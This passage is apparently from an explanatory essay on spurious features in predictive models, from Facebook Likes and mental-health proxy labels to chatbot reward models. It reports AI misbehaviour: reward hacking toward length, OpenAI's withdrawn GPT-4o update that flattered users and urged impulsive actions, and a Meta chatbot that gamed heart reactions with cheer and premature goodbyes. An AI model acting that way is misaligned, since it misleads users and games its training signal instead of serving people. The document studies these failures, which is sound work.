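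In *Geospatial foundation-model embeddings improve population estimation unevenly across space and scale*, Zhang, Cleary and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which of the 330 numbers mattered for estimating population in Brazil, Nigeria and the United States. They shuffled one number at a time among places and measured how much worse the estimates became. The search numbers generally mattered less than those for businesses and busyness, but the results varied too much to rank individual numbers. When they did the same with 23 ordinary map-based features, the important ones included night-time lights and building density, which anyone can understand and question. The embeddings still gave more accurate estimates than these features, except when Zhang and colleagues averaged US data up to counties, where the ordinary features explained 75% of the variance and the embeddings 66%.

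The original embeddings gave each place one fixed set of numbers, with search data from July 2022 only, so they could not follow the seasons. *Earth AI* (Bell, Aides and colleagues, 2025) introduced monthly versions, intended partly for nowcasting, and Google's *Understand the data* lists monthly embeddings from October 2023 onwards. A flu model built on these could again track winter rather than flu. A customer can remove the weather block but can't check the other numbers for queries that are merely seasonal, such as those about basketball. The customer can still test for the problem by training a model to predict the month from the search block alone. If it succeeds, the block contains information about the time of year, which a flu model could be using.

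## Models of individual people: Facebook Likes and signs of mental illness

The main confounder in a flu model is the season, because the model compares different weeks. A model of individual people can be confounded by any other difference between them, such as their age, their friends, how researchers recruited them and when their data were collected. Having data on 50,000 people rather than five winters makes chance matches less of a problem, but it doesn't remove the confounders.

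### Predicting traits from Likes

In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) studied 58,466 American volunteers who used a Facebook app called myPersonality. The volunteers had an average of 170 Likes each. A Like is a click that shows approval of a page, which might be about a band, a product or a joke.

The researchers made a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. A cell contained 1 if the person had liked the page and 0 otherwise. They then used singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds patterns of Likes that tend to occur together, to replace the columns with 100 scores per person, called components. For a numerical target such as age, they fitted a linear regression:

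age = α + β1C1 + β2C2 + … + β100C100

They used logistic regression for yes-or-no targets, and kept only 30 components for a few targets with little data. They tested every model by tenfold cross-validation. Each person had only one row, so the regression never made a prediction for someone it had been fitted to.

SVD can give a Like influence because of the other Likes it occurs with. Suppose exactly the same people like "Science" and "Curly Fries". SVD puts the two into one component with equal weight. If that component correlates with high intelligence, "Curly Fries" counts for as much as "Science" in the prediction. Because the steps are linear, anyone with the fitted model can calculate a single weight for each Like, which is not possible with Mulc and Steele's flu network.

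The table shows some of the results. AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Target | People with data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| African American or white | 7,000 | AUC 0.95 |
| Male or female | 57,505 | AUC 0.93 |
| Democrat or Republican | 9,752 | AUC 0.85 |
| Parents stayed together until the person was 21 | 766 | AUC 0.60 |
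| Age | 52,700 | r = 0.75 |
| Openness to experience | 54,373 | r = 0.43 |
| Intelligence | 1,350 | r = 0.39 |
| Satisfaction with life | 2,340 | r = 0.17 |

The AUC for telling gay men from straight men was 0.88. The paper describes this as being right in 88% of cases, where each case is a pair of men, one gay and one straight. Only 4.3% of the men were classed as gay, based on their Facebook profiles. With an AUC of 0.88, a cut-off that found 80% of the gay men would also flag roughly 20% of the straight men, so more than four in five of the men it flagged would be straight.

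Likes predict age so well that a model can use them to predict other traits that correlate with age. If a trait has a correlation of 0.3 with age, a model that learned only age from Likes would still predict the trait with a correlation of about 0.2. The published accuracies don't show how much of a prediction comes from age and how much from something more specific to the trait. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) did separate the effect of socio-demographic variables for income, using data from 2,623 Americans. Likes and status updates alone predicted income with a correlation of up to 0.43. Adding them to a range of socio-demographic variables explained another 6 to 16% of the variance, so they contained information about income that those variables did not.

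### Curly fries

Kosinski and colleagues also published lists of highly predictive Likes. The best predictors of high intelligence included "Thunderstorms", "The Colbert Report", "Science" and "Curly Fries", while those of low intelligence included "Sephora", "I Love Being A Mom", "Harley Davidson" and "Lady Antebellum". The researchers wrote that curly fries had no obvious connection with intelligence. The University of Cambridge's account of the study included another odd example, a page called "That Spider is More Scared Than U Are", which was associated with not smoking. Science News' *Facebook ‘likes’ can reveal users’ politics, sexual orientation, IQ* described the link between curly fries and intelligence as weak.

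A popular explanation is that the Like spread among similar friends. The first few people to like the page may have happened to be intelligent, and some of their friends may have seen the Like and copied it. Because people tend to have friends who resemble them, the page's fans would be more intelligent than average for as long as it stayed in those circles. The correlation would then come from a confounder, the social circle, rather than from the fries.

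Kosinski and colleagues did not propose or test this explanation, and nobody seems to have published a test since. They cited earlier work in which a person's place in a Facebook friendship network predicted sexual orientation, so friends resemble each other in at least some of the traits that Kosinski and colleagues studied. A test would need the date of each Like and a record of who was friends with whom. If the explanation is right, most new fans should be friends of existing fans, and the correlation should fade as the page spreads more widely.

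The link between "Curly Fries" and intelligence could also be due to chance. An average Like belonged to about 0.3% of the volunteers, or roughly four of the 1,350 with an intelligence score. "Curly Fries" probably had more fans than that, but among 55,814 Likes some will look informative by chance. Chance alone doesn't explain the model's overall accuracy, since its predictions reached a correlation of 0.39 for people left out of the fitting, but it could have done this even if some Likes on its list were meaningless.

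If the Like did spread among friends, it was a sound though odd feature, at least for estimating the intelligence of people in that network at that time. As with a basketball query in an ordinary winter, it worked because another condition happened to hold. It would stop working if the page became fashionable among other people, or if readers of the news coverage Liked it to seem intelligent.

Likes that look more ordinary have the same weakness. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on more popular pages such as "Britney Spears" and "Desperate Housewives", whose audiences can change in a few years. Readers may also accept a feature because it fits a stereotype. The researchers explained neither "Harley Davidson" nor "Curly Fries", but "Harley Davidson" attracted less comment.

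Cross-validation could not show how long such features would stay predictive, because all the volunteers came from one app in one country. If groups of friends had joined together, a Like that spread through one group would have appeared in both the training and the test data. Later studies reached similar accuracies with other samples. A meta-analysis described in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* found average correlations between 0.29 and 0.40 for the five main personality traits. These results are good evidence that online behaviour reflects personality, but they don't show whether a model fitted to one group of people would work on another.

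### Proxy labels for schizophrenia

Kosinski and colleagues had test scores for intelligence, but researchers who try to detect mental illness from posts often have no reliable record of who is ill. Diagnoses are private, so researchers use a proxy label, an online behaviour that they treat as a diagnosis. They might count someone as having schizophrenia if that person follows a schizophrenia charity or has tweeted "I have been diagnosed with schizophrenia".

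Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) compared three proxy labels with clinical diagnoses in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*. They trained one model on followers of a charity's Twitter account, another on people who said on Twitter that they had schizophrenia, and a third on people whose statements to that effect two psychiatrists had judged genuine after reading the surrounding tweets. They trained the fourth on patients diagnosed by clinicians who had donated their Facebook or Twitter archives to the study. Each model needed controls, meaning people without the label.

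All four models started with the same 550 candidate features: 500 common words and phrases, and 50 measures of emotion, thinking and style. The team tested each model on the same 20 patients and 9 healthy people, none of whom had been in the training data.

| Label in training | People with label | Controls | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on patients and healthy people | Correct, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
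| Follows the charity | 861 | 539 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 6 |
| Says they have schizophrenia | 412 | 345 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 14 |
| Says so, and psychiatrists agree | 153 | 107 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 16 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 68 | 46 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 22 |

The model that scored highest in cross-validation did worst on real patients, with an AUC of 0.20, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In four out of five pairs of a patient and a healthy person, it ranked the healthy person as more likely to be ill. Labelling all 29 people as patients would have been right for 20 of them, more than any of the proxy models got right.

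Reading the features might well have hidden this fault, which the better label exposed. The charity model's strongest signs of schizophrenia were "mental health", "help", "illness", "thanks" and "suicide", with "depression" close behind. The patient model's were "attack", "lifetime", "pray", "burning" and "angel". Someone choosing between the models from these lists would probably have picked the charity model, which got 6 out of 29.

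Reading the features helped explain the failure afterwards. A charity's followers include carers, clinicians and campaigners, and the model had learned how such people write. It flagged a healthy person who joked about mental health and treated swearing as a sign of health, although some patients swore a lot. The third model missed a patient who posted mainly about travel and hobbies. A sceptical reader could have noticed beforehand that "stigma" and "thanks" sound more like a campaign than an illness, but only by asking who writes these words as well as whether they relate to schizophrenia.

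The size of the failure is uncertain because the test included only 29 people and because the proxy data came from Twitter, while 99% of the posts from patients and their controls came from Facebook. To justify mixing the two sites, Ernala and colleagues compared the language on each. They found a similarity of 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for healthy people, and judged the sites equivalent. Yet when a similar calculation gave 0.907 for the charity followers and the patients, they took it as a sign that the two groups differed. Some of the drop may therefore come from the change of website.

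The patient model may also have had an unfair advantage. Of the 88 patients, 73 gave Facebook archives, compared with 32 of the 55 healthy people. A model that used only the site a person's posts came from would have an AUC of about 0.62. The team's main conclusion, that proxy labels need checking against patients, doesn't depend on the exact gap.

### Pop stars, horoscopes and old diagnoses

In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) trained classifiers to detect depression using data from Twitter and Reddit, and found that the classifiers lost substantial accuracy when moved between platforms. They also found several confounders that could lead researchers to overestimate how well a model works on the platform it was trained on.

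*Then and Now* (Harrigian and Dredze, 2022) shows examples of such confounders in a widely used set of tweets from 2012 to 2015. The tweets came from 477 people who had said they had a diagnosis of depression and 872 controls. The dataset's creators had matched the two groups by estimated age and gender. Researchers commonly remove tweets that mention a diagnosis or mental health from data like these, because a classifier could otherwise just detect the topic.

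Harrigian and Dredze then read the most influential words and phrases and the tweets they came from. The depression group contained unexpectedly many fan accounts for singers such as Harry Styles and Demi Lovato, and many automatic tweets about new followers. The control group contained unusually many daily horoscopes. Fans' discussions of young celebrities' mental health partly explained the fan accounts, but the horoscopes and follower tweets had no clear clinical meaning.

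Here, reading the features exposed the fault without needing a new population or a better label. Horoscopes are easy to spot because they have so little to do with mental illness. Reading the tweets as well as the feature words also helped, since a singer's name alone does not show that the writer runs a fan account.

After filtering out these tweets, Harrigian and Dredze tested how well models stayed accurate over time. They collected later tweets from as many of the same people as they could trace and divided the tweets into three periods. They trained a model on each period and tested it on all three, always on people who were not in its training data. The table shows the average AUC over 1,000 random splits of the people into training and test groups.

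| Trained on | Tested on 2012–15 | Tested on 2015–18 | Tested on 2018–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–15 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 2015–18 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 2018–21 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Training on newer tweets did not help, as the oldest model did about as well on later tweets as models trained on those years. Refitting improved the flu models because CDC supplied a new figure every week, but here the newer tweets still had the old labels. Someone who reported depression in 2014 may have recovered by 2019. The test could not show how much of the decline came from outdated labels and how much from tweets that revealed less.

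Words can also change their meaning. In *The Problem of Semantic Shift in Longitudinal Monitoring of Social Media* (2022), the same two researchers examined this in studies of mental health during the COVID-19 pandemic. "Isolation", for instance, might suggest loneliness in a post from 2019 and quarantine in one from 2020, but someone inspecting a list of words would see no difference.

Proxy labels remain common. *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025) criticises studies that infer a diagnosis from membership of a depression forum or from statements like "I have depression", and cites Ernala and colleagues' results. *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026) still lists proxy labels and the lack of a proper control group among the field's common limitations. Published accuracies therefore need to be interpreted with some care. *Language-Based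 Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, a meta-analysis, puts the average accuracy across 43 studies at 0.80. Ernala and colleagues' third model also reached 0.80 in cross-validation, but only 0.55 on the clinical test.

One remedy resembles the semantic filters for flu queries. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* describes models that must base their estimates, with varying strictness, on signs of the symptoms in PHQ-9, a questionnaire doctors use to screen for depression. The researchers trained models on one social media dataset and tested them on another, using three datasets in all, and the restricted models did substantially better than a standard language model. A strict version should ignore horoscopes, since they aren't symptoms. The restriction can't correct a wrong label, though, and a healthy person who writes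 about a friend's insomnia could still cause a false alarm.

### The same person in training and test data

Phones and fitness trackers avoid some of these problems because they record behaviour directly, but they produce many records per person. If researchers divide the records at random, the same person's records end up in both the training and the test data. A model can then predict the diagnosis by identifying the person. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) called this random division record-wise cross-validation in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, and compared it with subject-wise cross-validation, which keeps all of a person's records in the same set.

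They gave an invented example with four people. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person has ten records, all at the same speed. If the records are divided at random into training and test data, a test record at 0.4 has matching records in the training data, all labelled "healthy", and the model scores 100%. If the model is tested on people who are not in the training data, it misclassifies the slow healthy walker and the fast patient, and its accuracy is about 50%.

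The team then measured the effect on real phone data from 30 people, using models to recognise whether a person was sitting, standing, lying down, walking or climbing stairs. When records were divided at random, the error was about 2%, even with data from only two people. When each person's records were all kept in either the training set or the test set, the error was 27% with two people and fell to about 7% with all 30 and the largest training sets. The team also simulated a disease, which let them test each model on newly generated people. In these simulations, subject-wise testing came close to the true error, while record-wise testing made the models look much better than they were, especially when there were few people.

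The same weakness explains why sine waves matched flu when Bodnar and Salathé split their weeks at random. Inspecting the features would not have revealed it, because walking speed is a sensible sign of Parkinson's disease. The fault was in how the researchers tested the model. Almost half of the studies in Saeb and colleagues' review of phone and wearable research had split their data by record.

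Dividing data by record can be appropriate for some purposes. Saeb and colleagues point out that a model meant to follow one patient over time can train on that patient's past records, provided it is tested on later ones. Putting each person's records in only the training set or the test set does not prevent every spurious correlation. If all the patients wore one brand of tracker and all the healthy people wore another, a model could learn to recognise the brand and still pass the test. M. A. Little, in a published reply included in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies*, also argued that subject-wise testing leaves an important problem unsolved.

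Researchers now apply the stricter test to older benchmarks. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (2026) re-examined a standard set of recorded interviews by leaving out one person at a time. A small model that combined the text with scores from a language model reached a macro-F1 of 0.723, the highest reported under that test. (F1 combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive calls that are right, and macro-F1 averages this over the depressed and non-depressed groups.)

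### Four springs of phone data

A model that works on new people may still fail on data from a different year. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLOBEM Dataset*, followed students at one American university for ten weeks each spring from 2018 to 2021. There were 497 students, some of whom took part more than once. An app recorded their location, calls, screen use and nearby Bluetooth devices, and a Fitbit recorded their steps and sleep. The target came from established questionnaires about depression and anxiety, so the study did not need proxy labels from posts, but a questionnaire is not a diagnosis.

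The team tested how well 18 algorithms, including nine from earlier depression studies, could identify whether a student had at least mild symptoms. They trained the algorithms on data from some years and tested them on data from others, and also compared the years before and after the pandemic began. The algorithms could "barely generalize across datasets". The team's own algorithm did best, beating the baseline by 15.9% on balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to students with and without symptoms. The researchers still considered it far from ready for practical use.

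Here, testing on data from new years exposed the weakness, which inspection would probably have missed. The features that correlated most strongly with symptoms were short sleep and frequent unlocking of the phone at night. Both make sense to a psychiatrist, and their correlations with symptoms had the same sign in all four years. But those correlations were only a little above 0.1, so the features would reveal little about any one student.

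The pandemic was a confounder that affected everyone. Daily steps fell by nearly half in 2020, so a model that treated few steps as a sign of depression would have flagged many more students whatever their mood. Xu and colleagues also provided a version of each feature scaled to the student's own usual range, which removes a general drop like this one but can't correct for a change in what the behaviour means. A student who hardly went out in spring 2019 may have been avoiding people, but in spring 2020 the same record could have come from anyone under lockdown.

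## Models of human preference learned from votes and ratings

A reward model estimates how much people will like an answer from an AI system. AI companies train reward models on records of which of two answers someone chose, how an annotator rated an answer, or whether a user tapped a thumbs-up. They then train a chatbot by rewarding it for answers that the reward model scores highly.

Spurious features do more harm when a reward model is used to train a chatbot than they did in the flu models. If the reward model gives extra points for length, training will push the chatbot towards longer answers, whether or not they are better. Researchers call this reward hacking. The flu models did not have this problem, because people who searched for basketball were not trying to raise a flu estimate.

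### From choices to scores

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. Its training usually follows the Bradley–Terry rule, in which the probability that people choose answer A over answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If a reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer the first. The chance is 73% if the first answer leads by one point and 88% if it leads by two. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states the usual training objective as minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the recorded pairs. A model does this by giving higher scores to answers with features that chosen answers tend to have and rejected ones tend to lack.

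In an invented example, 1,000 people who don't care about length each compare a long answer with a short one. If only one answer is correct, they choose it 80% of the time. If both or neither are correct, they choose at random.

| | Pairs | Long answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Only the long answer is correct | 400 | 320 |
| Only the short answer is correct | 200 | 40 |
| Both are equally good | 400 | 200 |
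| All pairs | 1,000 | 560 |

A reward model that could recognise correctness would give a correct answer ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 extra points and add nothing for length. A model that could measure only length would give a long answer ln(560/440) = 0.24 extra points. Correctness is the confounder, as winter was for basketball and flu. Real reward models probably fall between these two, because correctness is often harder to detect than length.

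Training the chatbot then magnifies the bonus. Developers usually penalise a chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour, and a number β sets the strength of the penalty. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the formula for the behaviour that scores best under this penalty:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

Suppose the chatbot originally wrote long answers half the time and β is 0.1. A bonus of 0.24 multiplies the odds of a long answer by e^2.4, or about 11. The chatbot then writes long answers 92% of the time, although people had chosen them only 56% of the time and never because of their length.

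Current reward models still tend to give longer answers higher scores. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between length and score of 0.27 to 0.37 for three open models on a standard test set. Some of this correlation may reflect quality, since longer answers can be better.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that led the model to flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them towards impulsive actions. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to please people at the expense of truth or good judgement. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

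According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought the ratings had probably made the shift larger, since user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment. It didn't give the weights of the signals or a comparison with a version trained without the ratings, so readers can't tell from this account how much of the change the ratings caused.

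Other evidence makes the explanation plausible. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing preference data in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. It also warns that checking whether raters agree with each other won't remove a bias they share. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) showed that, to a first approximation, training on such data makes a chatbot more sycophantic if answers that endorse the user's belief have a higher average reward than answers that don't. They found that such gaps were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration tested.

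OpenAI had tested the update before launch. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and people seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a new version to some users and compares the results. But the A/B test measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, which was whether users liked the answers. It therefore could not reveal the fault, just as testing a flu model in an ordinary winter could not reveal that the model was following the calendar.

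Some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the model because the measurements looked good, which it later called the wrong decision. The testers had noticed a problem that the measurements missed, but their warning was vague. A list of what the reward signals favoured might have made it more precise, but nobody had one.

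### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed experiment at Meta, which used the heart, or "Love" reaction, that people can leave on a message from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart. The team chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later.

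Researchers at Meta trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a message would get a heart from a user. They used a million messages, oversampling those with hearts so that they made up 10% of the data. To check the model, they used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot. The scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes Meta had seen in live tests in how often users gave hearts. None of those versions had been trained to earn hearts, so the check couldn't show what would happen once one was.

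The team then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight on hearts. All three also had rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3). Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
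| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase was from about 1,000 hearts per million messages to 1,280. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the higher weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

Han and colleagues traced the chatbot's early goodbyes to its training data. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The end of the conversation is a confounder because it prompts both the farewell and the heart, so a chatbot does nothing to earn a heart by saying goodbye early.

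The farewells can account for little of the 28% increase in hearts. Even if the extra 2.1% of messages with "bye" had each earned hearts at twice the usual rate, they would have raised the total by only about 2%. The larger change was in tone, as the chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. Length was not the cause, because average length changed by no more than 2% and the team had checked beforehand that the reward model's scores depended little on it.

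The team found the "bye" problem by reading conversations and counting words. Someone could have made the same count in the training data before the chatbot was trained, but only if they had thought to look for farewells. Han and colleagues wrote that such reading doesn't scale and misses finer changes. They added that it is especially hard with user feedback, because users rather than researchers decide what the signal rewards.

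The team did know about one other problem in advance. The reward model gave low scores to refusals, even appropriate ones, because people seldom leave a heart when the chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

### Adjusting rankings for length and formatting

Public rankings of chatbots use votes too. On Chatbot Arena, people see answers from two models and vote for the better one, and a Bradley–Terry regression turns the votes into one score per model. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group behind the ranking added style to the regression:

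P(A wins) = σ(score of A's model − score of B's model + γ × difference in style)

The group calculated the difference in length as (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), then normalised it. Dividing by the sum makes a 20-word gap trivial between answers of 520 and 500 words (0.02) but large between answers of 40 and 20 words (0.33). The group calculated differences in the number of headers, lists and bold phrases in the same way.

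| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Both | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

Adding length to the regression reduced the apparent effect of lists by almost three-quarters, so voters seemed to favour lists mostly because they preferred the longer answers that contain them. The coefficient for length was 0.249. If its unit is one standard deviation, as seems likely, the longer of two answers from equally good models would win about 56% of the time.

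The adjustment moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Whether the new order is fairer depends on why people vote for long answers. LMSYS acknowledged that answers with explained reasoning may be both longer and better. Each model's score accounts for its average quality, but if a model's longer answers are also its better ones, the regression attributes some of that quality to length and so lowers the scores of models that write long answers.

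Later work adjusts for more features, though someone had to think of each one first. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, adds emojis and emotional tone, with a similar caution that positive answers may really be better. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also adjusts for loading time.

### Extracting features with a sparse autoencoder

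In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a method that finds the features without a predefined list. They subtracted the embedding of answer B from that of answer A, which gives 1,536 numbers that describe how the two answers differ but that people can't interpret. A sparse autoencoder then converts these numbers into a few active features that people can try to name.

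*Opening the Black Box* (2025), a study of recommender systems, sets out the equations. In slightly simplified form, they are

a = the K largest values of E(x − b), with all others set to zero

x̂ = Da + b

Here x is the original list of numbers, a is the list of features, and x̂ is an approximation of x built from the features alone. Training adjusts the weight tables E and D and the offset b to bring x̂ as close to x as possible. Because each x can use only a few features, a feature is useful only if it captures a difference that appears in many pairs, and people often have a word for such differences.

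Movva and colleagues used 32 features, of which about four were active in an average pair. They let feature values be negative, so a feature might be +2 if answer A has more bullet points and −2 if answer B does.

To name a feature, the researchers gave the language model GPT-5 five pairs of answers for which the feature had high values and asked what distinguished the two answers. They repeated this with other pairs to get five candidate names. A smaller model then judged which answer in each of 300 new pairs fitted each name better. The researchers kept the name whose judgements correlated best with the feature's values, if the correlation was statistically significant. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features in a dataset got a name that passed this test. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal components, an older way of summarising numbers, only 4.9 did.

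Finally, they measured each feature's link to people's choices with a logistic regression:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

From this they calculated how much the chance of winning changes, at equal length, when an answer has the feature.

### What people chose in seven datasets

The team left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. The table lists some of the largest effects, in percentage points.

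| Dataset | Raised the chance of winning | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusing a request (−31) |
| Community Alignment | Concrete, practical suggestions (+36) | Prose instead of lists (−48); sustainability (−34) |
| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without profanity (+14) | Expressing uncertainty or deflecting (−14); going along with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
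| PRISM | An informative answer of several sentences (+44) | Declining to give opinions on controversial topics (−14) |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice (+31) | A brief reply without substance (−12) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | A reflective, essay-like answer (+10) | Fulfilling a harmful request (−34) |
| Tulu 3 | Coherent, fluent language (+43) | A bare yes, no or label (−21) |

Some of these preferences conflict. Arena voters disliked refusals, while HH-RLHF annotators disliked answers that complied with violent or illegal requests. Jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit but less likely in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix such datasets, and Movva and colleagues warn that the combined effect is hard to predict.

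A dataset can reveal preferences only about things that differ between its answers. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instructions, but PRISM collected answers from 21 models, which often differed in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment asked a single model for four answers with diverse values, so its features are mostly about content.

"Emphasizes sustainability" scored −34, probably because annotators were rejecting answers that missed the point. In one pair, someone had asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or thrift shopping for the planet's sake. In another, someone wanted help building a first website and got advice about renewable energy. Without these examples, the name and score could mislead a reader into thinking that the annotators didn't care about the environment, though 75% of them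 described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these votes could still learn to mark down sustainability in general, including in answers to people who had asked about it.

### Relabelling a thousand votes

In most of the Arena pairs with the highest values on the refusal feature, one model had refused a toxic request and the other had complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the answer that complied. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions of a standard test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Its accuracy on the other questions, including those on mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

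Reversing the votes that the feature identified changed the behaviour its name suggested, which is good evidence that those votes were responsible. This is a stronger test than asking whether the name sounds right. The team didn't train a chatbot with the new reward model. Reversing the same votes also moved 16 of 30 models in the Arena ranking by at least 50 points. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that biasing less than 1% of the data was enough to give a model a strong preference for certain formatting.

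### Names as guesses

In the flu models, a feature was a query that someone had typed, and a reader only had to judge whether it made sense. Here, a feature's name is an estimate made by one language model and checked by another. The check is lenient, because with 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a name passes with a correlation of about 0.18. The average correlation was 0.33, which corresponds to about 11% of the variance in a feature's values. Even a perfect name would fall short of 100%, because the judging model could answer only "A", "B" or "neither". Movva and colleagues call the names a starting point and advise looking at the examples behind them.

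Some Community Alignment annotators explained in writing why they chose an answer, and 60% of these explanations matched at least one feature active for that pair of answers, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

The features leave out part of what a reward model learns. On average across the datasets, predictions from the 32 features achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. The figure was 93% on Arena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, so reading every feature there would reveal little about why the reward model preferred one answer to another.

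Other researchers inspect the reward model, which may have learned something different from what the votes contain. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) applies an autoencoder to a reward model's internal numbers and has GPT-4o name the features. *SparseRM* (2025) uses a similar method to predict which statements are true. Four of its ten strongest features are directly about correctness, with names such as "WRONG, untrue remarks". Another, "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling", could be a sensible sign of falsehood or a coincidence, and its name isn't enough to tell which.

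A system by He and colleagues compares an answer that a reward model scores high with one it scores low, and proposes a reason for the gap, such as a particular phrase or structure. To test the reason, a language model adds that feature to the low-scoring answer and removes it from the high-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. If the reason is right, the first edit should raise the reward model's score and the second should lower it.

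Most proposed reasons failed. Across three reward models, 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's suggestions passed both tests. After He and colleagues trained smaller models on the results of such tests, the rate was 38% to 48%. If rewriting moved each score up or down at random, a quarter would pass. Clumsy rewriting may have caused some failures, but a plausible reason from a language model is evidently more likely than not to be wrong, or at least to fail this test. The tests also can't show what is missing from the list, which researchers can find out only by planting a fault themselves.

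### Removing a bias can move it

Once developers have found an unwanted feature, they can penalise it. Lamparth and colleagues penalised length while training a small chatbot, subtracting points for every 100 tokens (word fragments) in an answer. The answers got shorter, as intended, but they also became more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

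The proposed explanation is that the reward model also gave higher scores to confident answers, so once the penalty cancelled the advantage of length, training pushed harder towards confidence. A developer who checked only answer length would have concluded that the penalty had worked.

The usual tests would miss this as well, because they score a fixed set of answers that the retrained chatbot didn't write. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), for instance, presents a reward model whose average score on mathematical answers hardly varies with length, which is an improvement on those answers. But Lamparth and colleagues proved that no test on a fixed set can distinguish removing a bias from moving it elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. None of the 30 published works they surveyed on reducing such biases reported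 enough evidence to tell the difference. They advise training a chatbot on the corrected reward and tracking several features of what it writes, including ones the correction wasn't aimed at.

### Whether warmth is spurious

Reward models have no equivalent of the CDC's flu figures, which eventually showed whether a feature had misled the flu model. Lamparth and colleagues define a feature as spurious if an answer's true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the answer's other features are fixed. But the true reward is whatever the chatbot is supposed to achieve, and people disagree about that.

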